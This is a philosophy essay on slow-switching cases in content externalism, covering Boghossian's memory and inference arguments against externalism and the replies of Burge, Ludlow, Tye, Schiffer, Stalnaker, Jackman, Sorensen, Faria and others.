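This reply works best for someone who has moved only once. Boghossian's traveller moves repeatedly, so the possibility that undermines his knowledge on Tuesday already existed on Monday and might have undermined it then too. However, a history of switches might undermine what Oscar says about his past thoughts without undermining his judgment about his present one. "I was thinking that water is wet" can be false if he reports the old thought with a different concept, while "I am thinking that water is wet" can't be false, however often he has moved.

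Bernecker rejects the platitude for another reason, that a person can remember something without knowing it. In *Self-Knowledge and the Bounds of Authenticity*, Bernecker (2009) points out that remembering requires a causal connection with a past state of mind, whereas knowing requires justification, and a person can lose the justification while keeping the memory. Suppose Oscar learns from the timetable that his train leaves at nine, and the next day a normally reliable colleague tells him, wrongly, that the timetable has changed. He still correctly remembers that the train leaves at nine, but he may no longer know it. In *Remembering Memory*, Bernecker (2025) describes the view he went on to defend, that remembering something doesn't require knowing it, believing it or having any justification for it.

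If that is right, Oscar could remember everything he knew on Monday and still know less on Tuesday after talking to the stranger. But this doesn't obviously help when a new concept has replaced the old one. Oscar then seems to have lost more than his justification, because he can no longer think the thought he is supposed to be remembering.

Brueckner considered what would happen if the old concept came back. An American settles in England, comes to mean the English plant by "chicory", and later recovers her original concept after moving home. She then says she remembers thinking, years ago, that chicory is bitter. Brueckner counts this as a true memory but not as knowledge. If she hasn't been told about the changes, there is a relevant alternative she can't rule out. If she has been told but doesn't know which concept she now has, she is no longer justified in what she says.

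Kraay finds this implausible because whether the American remembers her old thought would depend on the luck of having the right concept at the right time. Brueckner would also have no way to distinguish a memory from a statement about the past that happens to be true. The difference normally depends on how the past event caused the present state, and Brueckner admits that the causal link here is unusual, since the American lost one of the concepts involved and later regained it.

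### Whether a change of concept is forgetting

Brueckner also questioned the premise that Oscar forgot nothing. If a new concept has replaced the old one, Oscar tries to recall a thought about water and comes up with a thought about twater. He misdescribes his past because he no longer has the concept he needs to describe it correctly. If a friend tried to recall someone's name and came up with a different one, we would say that she had forgotten it.

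Kraay agrees that Oscar's memory has failed but denies that he has forgotten anything. A patient who loses most of her past through a botched lobotomy hasn't merely forgotten it, although her memory has failed. We are also more inclined to blame people for forgetting something, such as an anniversary, than for memory failures they couldn't prevent. Kraay thinks that a slow switch affects memory as the operation does, and so that the premise that Oscar has forgotten nothing still holds.

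It isn't clear that much depends on the word "forgetting". Nagasawa (2005), in *Externalism and the memory argument*, argues that the argument uses the notion in more than one sense. If forgetting means an ordinary lapse that a better memory would have prevented, then Oscar has forgotten nothing, but he could still have lost some of his knowledge in another way. If it means any failure to retain what one knew, then someone who forgets nothing does keep all his knowledge, but a traveller whose concept has gone has forgotten something. Either way, one of the premises is false. Lecture notes from MIT (2005) make the similar point that Oscar may have a perfectly good memory by the usual standards, and a compatibilist can still grant that he loses some information, whether or not we call that forgetting.

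Boghossian's stipulation doesn't avoid this problem. We can stipulate that Oscar's brain is healthy and that he would do well on any memory test. But if the switch takes away a concept, we can't also stipulate, without contradiction, that he keeps the thoughts that required it.

On the replacement account, it is also not so odd that a thought can be easy to know and difficult to remember. Oscar only has to use his concept while he has it to know the thought, but he must still have the concept twenty years later to remember it then.

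Kraay accepts that this answer blocks Boghossian's argument, but points out that it leaves a traveller unable to remember any thought whose concepts he has lost. If Ludlow is right that slow switches are common, such memory failures must be common too, and we would have little idea which of our own memories they had affected.

### Memory that keeps its original content

Burge avoids this problem by denying that Oscar loses the old concept. In 1998 he explained how what he called preservative memory would work after a switch. In a passage Kraay quotes, he says that "the memory content is fixed by the content of the thinking that it recalls". If Oscar thought on Earth that water is wet, and his memory comes from that thought by the right sort of causal path, then the memory is about water, wherever he is when he recalls it.

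A photograph is similar in this respect. A holiday picture shows a particular lake because that lake was in front of the camera. It still shows that lake after its owner moves house, even if the owner can't tell the lake from another that looks exactly like it.

On this view, Oscar can know after the switch what he was thinking before it, so the premise that he doesn't know is false. He can correctly say that he was thinking that water is wet, using the concept his memory has preserved. He still can't answer the stranger, because preserving a content doesn't enable him to compare it with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if an incompatibilist simply stipulates that Oscar doesn't later know what he thought, Burge can instead reject the premise that Oscar has forgotten nothing, since not knowing would mean that his memory had failed.

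Ludlow objects that an externalist isn't entitled to preservative memory. He holds that a person's present surroundings determine the contents of her present thoughts, so even if some mechanism could preserve an old content for years, Oscar could no longer have a thought with that content. Kraay replies that this begs the question against Burge, who never held that present surroundings determine the content of every thought. When Burge introduced the arthritis patient in 1979, he allowed that his argument might not apply to all mental contents, so memories could be an exception.

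Burge also gives a positive reason to expect old concepts to last. "Concepts mark abilities", he writes, and moving somewhere and learning new concepts doesn't generally destroy an ability, especially if one still has a use for it. A driver who moves to Britain and gets used to keeping left can still drive on the right when she visits France. Oscar still has a use for his old concept whenever he thinks about his childhood. The comparison isn't perfect, because the driver knows she has two ways of driving and can choose between them, while Oscar doesn't know he has two concepts.

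The philosophers David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith object that people reconstruct what they remember, so memory doesn't preserve contents in the way Burge needs. They think that whenever someone reasons from a remembered premise, her justification is partly empirical. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* (2002) defends Burge but accepts that he needs to explain the mechanism. It proposes "anaphoric thinking", named after the way a pronoun takes its reference from an earlier word. In "Anna rang, and she was cross", "she" refers to Anna because "Anna" does, and the listener needs no further means of picking her out. If Oscar's memory referred back to his original thought in a similar way, it would be about whatever that thought was about, and he wouldn't have to know which liquid that was.

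### Memory that follows the environment

Ludlow and Tye held the opposite view in the 1990s, as did Bernecker in 1998. They thought that what Oscar's memory is about depends on where he is when he recalls it. Ludlow wrote, in a passage Kraay quotes, that "the content of a memory is fixed at the time recollection takes place". On this view, a memory that was about water is about twater after a slow switch. In a 1998 symposium with Heal, Tye presented this as a consequence of Putnam's story. He said that anyone who accepts Twin Earth arguments about some thoughts should accept them about some memories too.

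In a Twin Earth story about memory, Oscar remembers swimming in water, and his twin, who is the same on the inside, remembers swimming in twater. This gives us good reason to think that the content of a memory depends on the environment. But neither man has ever left his planet, so each recalls the swim in the same surroundings in which he took it. We therefore can't tell from the story whether the content depends on the earlier surroundings or the later ones, and Burge can accept the story as readily as Tye can.

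The view has an obvious problem, which Frank Hofmann pointed out in 1995. On Earth, Oscar says truly that as a child he thought water was delicious. If the memory comes to be about twater, then twenty years later he says falsely that as a child he thought twater was delicious, since he had never come across twater as a child. A false memory has replaced a true one, even though Oscar hasn't become confused or careless and nothing about his childhood has changed.

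Ludlow at first answered that no single memory changes from true to false. Instead, one memory replaces another, and the new one can be perfectly reliable in the environment where it occurs. In his example, he learns that water is wet, moves without noticing, and later recalls that twater is wet. This recollection seems as reliable as the earlier one would have been. Kraay observes that this reply addresses a different question. "Twater is wet" is true, but Burge and Boghossian were arguing about reports of one's own past thoughts. The report "I was thinking that twater is wet" is false, because the traveller was thinking about water.

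Ludlow and Bernecker then suggested that memory's job is to give us information about the past relative to our present environment, not to replay old contents. The idea is attractive because a historian does something similar, and useful, when she converts a medieval price into modern money. But her result is still true because she changes the figure when she changes the currency. A traveller who remembers in the way Ludlow describes is more like a reader who finds "ten francs" in an old account book and takes it to mean ten euros.

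Kraay makes a related objection. A thought about twater can't count as a memory of Oscar's earlier thought, because it doesn't involve the concept of water he used then and isn't about the liquid he was thinking of. Oscar also can't learn anything from it about how the two planets differ, since he can't tell them apart.

By 1999 Ludlow had conceded that some of these memories are literally false. If Oscar fell into water as a boy, he is wrong when he recalls falling into twater. But Ludlow now argued that such memories are still useful. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in water, his memory will later give him the belief that people can drown in twater, "and a good thing too!" He needs to be careful near lakes on either planet.

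The drowning example seems stronger than it is because the belief is true as well as useful. It is a belief about what liquids of this kind generally do, and Twin Earth is so much like Earth that most such beliefs stay true when applied to the other liquid, though a belief about water's chemical composition would not. But Oscar never fell into twater or thought about it as a boy, however similar the planets are. Since the memory argument is about what he used to think, the drowning example supports a kind of memory that Boghossian hadn't challenged.

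Both men later changed their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernecker had moved by 2004 to a view much like Burge's, and defended it again in 2010. Also in 2004, Ludlow came to think of a memory as something extended in time, with stages that have different contents. Kraay had already criticised an earlier version of this idea, from Ludlow's 1999 book, in which a single thought could have water content at one time and twater content at another. Externalists usually treat a thought about water and a thought about twater as two thoughts, rather than as one thought whose content has changed, though they accept that the sentence "water quenches thirst" can express different contents at different times.

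### Water, now and with gin

Tye's best evidence was Oscar's remark: "Water is all I drink now, but years ago I drank water with gin." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye argues that the first "water" refers to XYZ, or twater, and that comparing past and present habits requires a single liquid, so the memory in the second half must now be about twater too.

Heal's mirror-image reading starts from the second "water" instead, so both uses refer to H2O. On this reading, Oscar's remark about the present takes its content from his past.

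These readings make different parts of the remark true. In the table, I add a reading on which Oscar switches from talking about one liquid to talking about another in the middle of his sentence.

| Reading | "Water is all I drink now" | "Years ago I drank water with gin" |
|---|---|---|
| Tye's: XYZ both times | True | False |
| Heal's mirror image: H2O both times | False | True |
| XYZ, then H2O | True | True |

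On both Tye's view and Heal's mirror image, the comparison requires a single liquid, and so half of the remark has to be false. That is a reason to doubt the requirement. An American who has lived in London since he was twenty might say, "Football is all I watch now, but years ago I played football." He watches soccer and played American football. The sentence has the form of a comparison, but both halves are true because he uses "football" for two games. Unlike Oscar, he knows he is talking about two things, and he may be joking. Oscar sincerely intends to talk about one liquid, but he can still be talking about two.

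Goldberg's suggestions for interpreting a traveller support the reading on which both halves are true. Oscar may well intend the second "water" to mean whatever he mixed with gin years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this description refers to the water on Earth even if we interpret Oscar's words as his neighbours on Twin Earth use them, because he actually mixed Earth's water with gin.

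Suppose Oscar says, "Water is all I drink now, but years ago I drank it with gin." The word "it" seems to take its reference from "water", so he can't easily be talking about two liquids. If his memory is of a glass on Earth, but "it" refers to the liquid he drinks now, he can't put what he remembers into words without getting something wrong. I think this is better evidence for Heal's diagnosis, that he has confused two kinds of liquid, than for Tye's claim that the content of his memory has changed.

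### The psychology of remembering

Tye, Burge and Ludlow drew their conclusions about memory almost entirely from imagined cases. Psychologists have studied what people do when they remember, and some of their results cast doubt on whether memory often preserves a content exactly. Bernecker's 2009 paper quotes the psychologist Susan Engel, who says that people usually construct a memory when they need it, from pieces they may have stored separately. It is normal for them to add, change and leave out details. Bernecker regards this processing as part of what memory is for, rather than a malfunction, though he thinks Engel loses sight of the requirement that a memory be true to the original.

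He therefore thinks that a person can know what she used to think without now representing exactly the same content. Her present content must be either the same as the original or sufficiently similar to it, meaning that the original entails it. Suppose Oscar once thought that there was cold water in the pond, and now recalls only having thought that there was water in it. If there is cold water in a pond, there is water in it, so the missing detail doesn't stop him from knowing what he thought.

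Bernecker's more relaxed standard gives different results for slow switches, depending on the account of Oscar's concepts. If his memory has come to be about twater, it still isn't similar enough to the original thought, because "there is water in the pond" doesn't entail "there is twater in the pond". But if his old concept has widened to cover both liquids, the entailment holds, since if there is H2O in the pond, then there is either H2O or XYZ in it. His memory could then be close enough to the original thought, even though his concept has changed without his noticing.

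Jay Richardson uses the science of memory to answer the memory argument. Richardson's recent paper in *Mind & Language*, *Slow switching and the psychology of memory*, claims that everyone in the debate has overlooked this science, and uses it to defend externalism. The paper also presents elements of a theory of what episodic memories represent. Episodic memories are memories of particular events in one's own life, such as falling into a pond, rather than of general facts, such as that people can drown. In the summary of a talk on the same work, Richardson says that this kind of approach promises to replace purely armchair treatments of slow switching and suggests a new view of how theories of memory bear on theories of self-knowledge.

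The focus on episodic memory is welcome because the memory argument concerns a particular thought that Oscar had on a particular day. Ludlow's drowning example shows how easily a defence can shift to general knowledge instead. But the claim that everyone has overlooked the science is too strong. Bernecker used Engel's work in 2009, and in *Remembering Memory* he recalls spending two years on the psychological and philosophical literature at the end of the 1990s.

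Psychological findings can't settle the dispute without some theory of content. Suppose experiments established that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it. Burge could say that Oscar rebuilds his memories with the concepts he had on Earth, and Ludlow could say that he uses the concepts he has now. An experimenter who compared Oscar with someone internally identical to him but with a different history would find no difference in how the two remember, though on Burge's view they may be remembering different things. A theory of what episodic memories represent would have to explain why this difference in history does or doesn't matter.

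## Reasoning with a word that has two referents

On Burge's account of memory, Oscar still has his old concept of water after twenty years on Twin Earth, alongside a new one for the liquid in his taps. He doesn't know that he has two, so he may use both in the same piece of reasoning. Boghossian argued in the early 1990s that this is a further problem for externalists, because if they are right, people can't always tell by reflection whether their own reasoning is valid.

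### Pavarotti at Lake Taupo

Boghossian's example, which Jackman retells in some detail, concerns an opera fan called Peter. On holiday in New Zealand, Peter comes across Luciano Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo and has a long conversation with him. Some time later, someone moves Peter to Twin Earth without his knowledge, and over the years most of his words come to mean what his neighbours mean by them. One evening he hears Twin Pavarotti sing. The next day he thinks back to the lake and reasons as follows:

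1. Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
2. Last night's singer was Pavarotti.
3. So last night's singer once swam in Lake Taupo.

Boghossian holds that a thought drawn from Peter's memory of the lake is still about the man on Earth, while a thought drawn from last night's concert is about his twin. With the referents marked, the inference is this:

1. Earth's Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
2. Last night's singer was Twin Pavarotti.
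3. So last night's singer once swam in Lake Taupo.

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Here both premises are true, but the conclusion is false, assuming that Twin Pavarotti never swam in Lake Taupo or its twin. Peter takes his reasoning to have the valid form "*a* is F, *s* is *a*, so *s* is F", but its actual form is "*a* is F, *s* is *b*, so *s* is F", which is invalid.

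Logicians call this mistake equivocation, and people can usually catch it by thinking harder. In a textbook example, the end of a thing is its perfection, death is the end of life, and therefore death is the perfection of life. Anyone who thinks about the word "end" can see that it means "purpose" in the first premise and "finish" in the second.

Peter can't do this with "Pavarotti". If he compares the face and voice of the man at the lake with those of last night's singer, they match. If he asks himself whom he means by the name in each premise, he answers "Pavarotti" both times. Self-verifying judgments don't help him either. He can correctly judge both that he is thinking that Pavarotti once swam in the lake and that he is thinking that last night's singer is Pavarotti. Each judgment reuses the concept in the thought it reports, so he can make both without finding out that the concepts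 differ.

Peter would have to investigate his surroundings and his own past, and even that might not be enough. Faria (2009) remarks in *Unsafe reasoning* that Peter won't find a flight ticket from Earth to Twin Earth in his jacket pocket.

### Transparency

Boghossian's name for what Peter lacks is transparency. Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, divides it into two parts:

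- Transparency of sameness: if two of a person's thoughts have the same content, she can know from the armchair that they do.
- Transparency of difference: if two of her thoughts have different contents, she can know from the armchair that they do.

Together they amount to the claim that people always have comparative knowledge of content. In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian accepts, for the sake of discussion, a later version that covers only thoughts a person is having at the moment. This version is harder to reject. We might blame memory if Oscar can't compare today's thought with one he had twenty years ago, but Peter has both premises in mind at once.

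Peter's inference is a failure of transparency of difference. Boghossian illustrates a failure of transparency of sameness with an example that Kripke published in 1979. A man hears Ignace Paderewski play the piano and concludes that Paderewski is a great pianist. Later he hears a politician called Paderewski speak at a rally. He believes that no politician could be a great musician, so he decides that this Paderewski isn't a great pianist. But the pianist and the politician were the same man, who was prime minister of Poland. If the meaning of a name is simply the person it refers to, the man has contradicted himself, and he can't discover this by reflection.

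When someone seems to believe a contradiction, a follower of Frege would say that he has two concepts of the same thing, as with zucchini and courgettes. Boghossian credits Brian Loar with showing that externalists can't always give this answer. In Loar's example, a boy called Paul learns the word "chat" from his French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and comes to believe that all chats have tails. He then visits his English cousins, who own a tailless Manx cat, and learns that not all cats have tails. On Burge's social externalism, Paul's "chat" means what French speakers mean by it and his "cat" means what English speakers mean by it. Both words therefore express the concept of a cat, and Paul believes a contradiction.

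### Rationality and logic

If Peter's case is possible, Boghossian concluded in 1992, externalism conflicts with "the a priority of our logical abilities", that is, with people's ability to check from the armchair whether an inference is valid. He later restated the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by introspection alone.
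- Peter can't avoid them by introspection alone.
- Peter is fully rational.

An externalist who accepts the addition account seems committed to the second claim. The third is hard to deny, because Peter lacks only a piece of information about where he has been, and he isn't careless or confused.

Boghossian defends the first claim by arguing that we call people irrational when they mishandle the information they have, not when they have too little. Suppose scientists secretly removed a woman's brain last night and are now feeding it false experiences. Most of her beliefs about her surroundings are wrong, but she is rational to keep them, and it would be irrational for her suddenly to believe the truth. So a rational person can believe falsehoods, and even two things that couldn't both be true, such as that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O doesn't. But on the traditional view, a rational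 person can't believe both that water boils at 100 degrees and that water doesn't.

In the second pair, unlike the first, one thought is the negation of the other. This difference matters to rationality only if the thinker can recognise it by reflection. If she needed a chemist, or a record of her travels, to find out whether two of her thoughts contradicted each other, believing both would be another case of missing information. So Boghossian argues that without transparency, we lose the distinction between errors of reasoning and errors of fact, and conforming to logic is no longer part of being rational.

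The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same problem with a scientist in 1750 who reasonably denies that water is H2O. It suggests that, for an externalist, he is denying that water is identical with itself, which would make him inconsistent when he was merely ignorant. But this follows only if a concept's content is nothing more than what it refers to. An externalist can say that the scientist has two concepts of one liquid, as Boghossian himself assumes in the example about boiling. Peter's case is harder to answer because his two concepts would seem the same to him however finely we distinguished contents.

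The result is particularly awkward for Burge, who based people's entitlement to self-knowledge on critical reasoning. Sorgiovanni points out that Burge takes a person's reasons to be rational relations between her mental states. So if a slow switch can prevent Peter from knowing whether his premises support his conclusion, it can prevent him from knowing his own reasons.

*Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"* (Boghossian 2014) argues that externalists can't solve the problem by treating names as a special case. We already make one such exception. A person may see the same apple twice without realising it, and believe of it first that it is wholesome and then that it isn't. We don't call her irrational, and we could be equally lenient about beliefs that involve names. But Peter can make the same mistake with a general term. He remembers that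 there was water in a lake on Earth, sees that there is water in the lake in front of him, and infers that there is water in both lakes. If we excluded every belief that involved a general term, Boghossian says, there would be nothing left to assess.

### One man throughout

Stephen Schiffer replied in 1992 that Peter's name doesn't change its referent partway through the argument. Jackman reports Schiffer's point that Peter could combine his premises into one sentence and say that Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo and was last night's singer. The name then occurs only once, so it refers to only one man, and part of what Peter says is false whichever man that is.

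| Who "Pavarotti" refers to | "Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo" | "Last night's singer was Pavarotti" | Is the inference valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's Pavarotti, then his twin | True | True | No |
| Earth's Pavarotti both times | True | False | Yes |
| Twin Pavarotti both times | False | True | Yes |

The conclusion is false in every row, but in the last two Peter reaches it by valid reasoning from a false premise. His case looks this way to most people, as an error of fact rather than logic.

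Combining two sentences can change what they mean, however. In a town with a river, "The bank is muddy" and "The bank charges for overdrafts" may both be true. If someone says "The bank is muddy and charges for overdrafts", she has said something false or made a joke. That doesn't show that the two original sentences were about the same thing.

Schiffer also needs to explain which man Peter refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Twin Pavarotti may be the more natural choice, and Tye's replacement account gives the same result, because on it Peter no longer has his old concept. If Peter does refer to Twin Pavarotti, however, his vivid and accurate memory of a swim becomes a false belief about someone he had never met at the time.

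In 1998, Burge answered that when people reason from something they remember, later uses of the word take their referent from the remembered use, much as a pronoun takes its referent from an earlier noun. Peter's reasoning is then like saying, "Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo, and last night's singer was him." Both "Pavarotti" and "him" refer to Earth's Pavarotti, so the memory is true and the inference is valid, but the second premise is false.

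But suppose Peter starts with the concert. He thinks that the singer he heard yesterday is Pavarotti, and then that Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo. Now the first use of the name refers to Twin Pavarotti, the second refers to him too, and the false premise is the one about the lake. Jessica Brown objected that which man Peter thinks about shouldn't depend on which premise he thinks of first, and both Boghossian and Jackman agree with her. Laura Schroeter adds that a person may form two beliefs separately and only later bring them together. Peter may have had a true belief since last night that the singer was Pavarotti. On Burge's account, this belief becomes false, or is replaced by a false one, when Peter uses it to draw a conclusion about the lake.

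De Sá Pereira (2019), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, raises a different objection. In his example, Peter reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti once floated on water, and that Pavarotti therefore once got wet. If "water" refers to H2O throughout, the inference is valid and both premises are true. If it refers to twater throughout, the inference is still valid, but the second premise is false because Pavarotti never floated on twater. De Sá Pereira concludes that these are two different pieces of reasoning, and that Peter can't tell which one he is carrying out. This objection applies even if Burge is right that Peter commits no fallacy.

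### A hidden premise

Other philosophers reply that Peter's name does have two referents, but that his reasoning includes a further premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parent proposes that Peter tacitly assumes that his two concepts refer to the same man. This assumption makes the inference valid. It is false, but a rational person can easily be wrong about which planet's tenor he has been listening to.

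It is hard to say where such assumptions stop. Faria sets out the regress. Suppose someone thinks that *a* is F and *b* is G, and wants to conclude that something is both F and G. She needs the further premise that *a* is *b*. But "*a*" occurs in both this premise and the first, and she could be equivocating between the two occurrences. To exclude that, she needs another premise about "*a*", which contains yet another occurrence of it. If every repeated word requires a premise to connect its uses, no argument is ever complete. Brown raised a similar worry about tacit assumptions, and Parent replied that the regress may be harmless and may even correctly describe how Peter thinks.

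One way to stop the regress is to deny that an assumption has to be a thought. Robert Stalnaker, in a 2008 book that Boghossian discusses at length, says that people mostly presuppose something by failing to recognise that it might be false. In his example, John points to the bow of a ship and says it is an aircraft carrier. He then points to the stern of a different ship, which he takes to be the same one, says it is British, and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. Stalnaker would describe John as presupposing that the bow and stern belong to the same ship, although the question never crossed his mind.

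Boghossian objects that we can't credit people with whatever presupposition would make their arguments valid, because some people reason badly. John would understand straight away if someone told him that there were two ships, but Peter has only one word for two liquids, so telling him that the lake contains "water and not water" would baffle him. He would need a lesson in chemistry and probably in the philosophy of language. Boghossian compares him to someone who gives an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without realising that it depends on another unproved conjecture. With enough instruction this person might come to accept the conjecture, but that doesn't mean he was presupposing it.

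In his later paper, Boghossian adds that Peter couldn't even think the missing premise on purpose. If he thought that twater is water, he would take himself to have thought that water is water. But someone who has two concepts can normally combine them freely. A person with the concepts of coriander and diamond, for example, can ask whether coriander is diamond. Boghossian wonders whether Peter's inability shows that he doesn't really have both concepts. If it does, Boghossian's own argument against externalism is also threatened, since it assumes that Peter has both.

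These objections are weaker when Peter remembers a particular occasion. He could easily understand that last night's singer isn't the man he met at the lake, or that the liquid in this lake isn't the liquid in that one. Boghossian mentions thoughts of this kind but sets them aside because they don't contain Peter's two concepts of water. Still, we can use them to state his factual mistake in words he would accept. That doesn't work if Peter has forgotten the holiday and remembers only that Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo, because he can then pick out the man only by name.

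Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye avoid the missing premise by changing the standard of rationality. In a 2012 book they imagine someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs, that Rudolph is a reindeer, and that Rudolph therefore has four legs. The speaker means a reindeer by the first "Rudolph" and a human by the second. A hearer who has good reason to think there is only one Rudolph isn't irrational to accept the argument. As Boghossian reconstructs their view, a person who reasons fallaciously can still be rational if she rationally believes that her reasoning contains no fallacy.

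This seems too generous. Suppose a trusted teacher tells a student that if all poets are dreamers and Anna is a dreamer, then Anna must be a poet. The student has good reason to believe that the inference is valid, but she still makes a logical mistake, and no fact about poets or Anna would excuse it. Sainsbury and Tye need to limit their excuse to beliefs about whether a word has kept its referent, but then it is no longer a general account of rationality.

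### Competence without validity

Mikkel Gerken (2013) also treats Peter as relying on something false, but not as a step in Peter's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerken attributes to Peter a competence in treating repeated concepts as the same. Peter shows this competence in how he reasons, much as a cyclist shows her sense of balance in how she rides. He doesn't need a further thought to connect the two uses of "Pavarotti", so no regress starts.

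Gerken, unusually, concludes that Peter's inference gives him warrant for believing that yesterday's singer once swam in Lake Taupo, because treating a repeated name as naming one person usually leads people to the truth, and Peter does this as well as anyone. The drawback of this view is that an invalid inference can give someone as much warrant for its conclusion as a valid one would.

The warrant also depends on how rare Peter's situation is. If people often moved between planets, or if unnoticed changes of meaning were as common as Ludlow believes, then people would often be mistaken in treating a repeated word as having one referent. Gerken's reply would then be weakest for the people whose words changed referent most often.

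According to the encyclopedia, François Recanati replies that neither use of "Pavarotti" refers determinately to anyone, because Peter has confused the two men. Equivocation requires two different referents, so on this view Peter hasn't equivocated. Parent answers that this changes the example, because Boghossian stipulated that Peter had undergone a slow switch, so that "Pavarotti" in the second premise refers to the singer on Twin Earth.

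Field's account of partial reference gives a neat version of Recanati's idea. Each of Peter's premises is true of one man and false of the other, so on this account neither premise is true or false. But their conjunction is false whichever man "Pavarotti" is taken to refer to, because neither man both swam in Lake Taupo and sang last night. Peter's mistake is then to believe this conjunction, although neither half of it is false. The drawback is that when Peter tells a friend he heard Pavarotti last night, he hasn't said anything true, even though he did hear him and the friend knows whom he means.

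### What the ascription is for

All of these replies assume there is a fact about whom Peter is thinking of. Stalnaker denies that a single fact holds for every purpose. On his view, we ascribe thoughts to people to explain how their actions depend on how they take the world to be, and the correct description can vary with the situation of the person giving it. He agrees with Boghossian that assessments of reasoning "cannot turn on facts that are inaccessible to the subject". But he thinks Peter's thoughts are transparent because a good explanation of Peter's behaviour will usually describe them that way, not because Peter inspects them.

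Suppose Peter meets Twin Pavarotti after the concert and greets him like an old friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might explain this by saying that Peter falsely remembers seeing the man in front of him swim in Lake Taupo. If we are writing Peter's biography, we will say that he correctly remembers seeing Earth's Pavarotti swim there. Neither description is more accurate in general, and neither describes Peter as equivocating.

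Boghossian objects that this account is circular. Ascribing a thought to Peter is itself a thought, so its content also needs explaining. If that content depends on how a second interpreter interprets the first, we need a third to interpret the second. He also asks what stops the interpreter from ascribing whatever suits her. Stalnaker can't simply reply that she must get Peter's thoughts right, because on his account Peter has no thoughts independently of any interpreter. Stalnaker could say that Peter's behaviour constrains her, but Peter would behave the same way whether he was equivocating or had one false belief.

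Jackman tries to keep the flexibility without making Peter's thoughts depend on anyone else. He holds that a word's referent depends on which of the speaker's own beliefs matter most to the speaker in the context. In one of his examples, Frank, a seven-year-old, has covered his school with graffiti. If someone says that the principal should call Frank's mother, she means the woman who is bringing him up, but if she says that Frank gets his freckles from his mother, she means the woman whose genes he has. If Frank is adopted, these are different women, even if the speaker doesn't know it.

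Similarly, Peter usually refers to Earth's Pavarotti when he reminisces about the lake and to Twin Pavarotti when he discusses the concert. But according to Jackman, an argument takes place in a single context, so "Pavarotti" must refer to the same man throughout. Which man that is depends on what matters most to Peter, not on which premise comes first, so Jackman avoids Brown's objection to Burge.

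The example of Frank's mother also shows what is wrong with this reply. The school secretary might reason that the principal should call Frank's mother, that Frank gets his freckles from his mother, and that the principal should therefore call the woman who gave Frank his freckles. Most people who knew about the adoption would say that both premises were true and that the secretary had equivocated on "mother". Jackman has to say that one of the premises became false when the secretary put them together. This is at least as hard to understand as why the order of the premises should matter. People do equivocate within a single argument, as in the example about death, so Jackman also needs to explain why the rule of one context doesn't prevent that.

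### Luck in reasoning

Some externalists think that all these replies concede too much. Ruth Millikan and Timothy Williamson, among others, regard transparency as a relic of Descartes's picture of the mind. If people never had the ability to tell by reflection alone whether any two of their thoughts have the same content, accepting externalism doesn't mean giving it up.

In 1998, Roy Sorensen argued that reasoning well depends partly on luck, as acting well does. Philosophers had discussed moral luck since the 1970s, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel wrote about drivers. If two people drive equally recklessly through a red light and only one hits a child running after a ball, we judge that driver more severely. Sorensen thought that Peter and someone who had never left Earth might likewise reason with equal skill, but that only Peter would commit a fallacy.

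Faria gives an everyday example of the flaw in Peter's reasoning, one that doesn't involve travel between planets. One afternoon he stops to pet a golden retriever in a neighbour's garden and thinks that it is a very friendly dog. Two days later he sees a retriever there that ignores him and races about, and he thinks that it is a very restless dog. He concludes that some dog in the neighbourhood is both friendly and restless. But the neighbour breeds retrievers, and Faria had seen two different dogs from the same litter.

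Faria thinks such reasoning is always unsafe. Even when we infer from "Laura is Canadian" and "Laura is blonde" that Laura is a blonde Canadian, we rely on there being one Laura. We can't turn this into a premise without starting the regress, so we have to take it for granted, and sometimes we will be wrong. He therefore suggests asking whether the reasoner's ignorance was excusable. A reasoner who knew that his neighbour bred retrievers should have considered that there might be two dogs, but Peter had no way of knowing about his move. Faria complains that philosophers have been eager to excuse reasoners because they keep discussing a case in which nobody could have known better.

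Boghossian takes Sorensen and Faria to reject his third claim, that Peter is fully rational. On their view, as he describes it, rationality can be a matter of luck, and Peter is unlucky. Boghossian finds this very hard to accept, and Faria quotes him as calling it "implausible in the extreme" that Peter should be a less capable reasoner than a counterpart whose inference happens to be valid. But someone who believes in logical luck can agree that the two are equally capable. If two equally good archers shoot equally well and a gust of wind carries one arrow wide, the archer who missed is no less skilled. Similarly, Peter may be as capable a reasoner as anyone and still fall short of full rationality when he draws this conclusion.

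On this view, how rational a person is depends partly on where she has been, not only on how she handles her information. A theory of logical luck also has to explain what makes someone a capable reasoner, if it isn't avoiding simple fallacies. Faria's distinction between excusable and inexcusable ignorance is a start. It explains why we blame the man who ignored what he knew about his neighbour, but not how Peter, whose fallacy we excuse, differs from the student who misjudged the argument about poets.

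Sorensen tried to draw that line by distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic equivocation. The argument about death is an intrinsic equivocation, which the thinker could catch by reflection. An extrinsic equivocation occurs when someone thinks "it is hot here" in one place and "it is humid here" in another, then concludes that it is hot and humid here. Sorensen pointed out that even an internalist must admit that "here" can change its referent in this way.

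De Sá Pereira doubts that the comparison with "here" helps, because "here" has a fixed rule for picking out a place wherever it is used, whereas "water" has different meanings on the two planets. He also denies that the two kinds of fallacy are sharply distinct. Suppose one community uses "end" only for a purpose and another only for a finish, and a traveller moves between them without noticing. The traveller could combine a remark his father used to make with a sentence he learned later and conclude that death is the perfection of life, committing the textbook fallacy in circumstances like Peter's.

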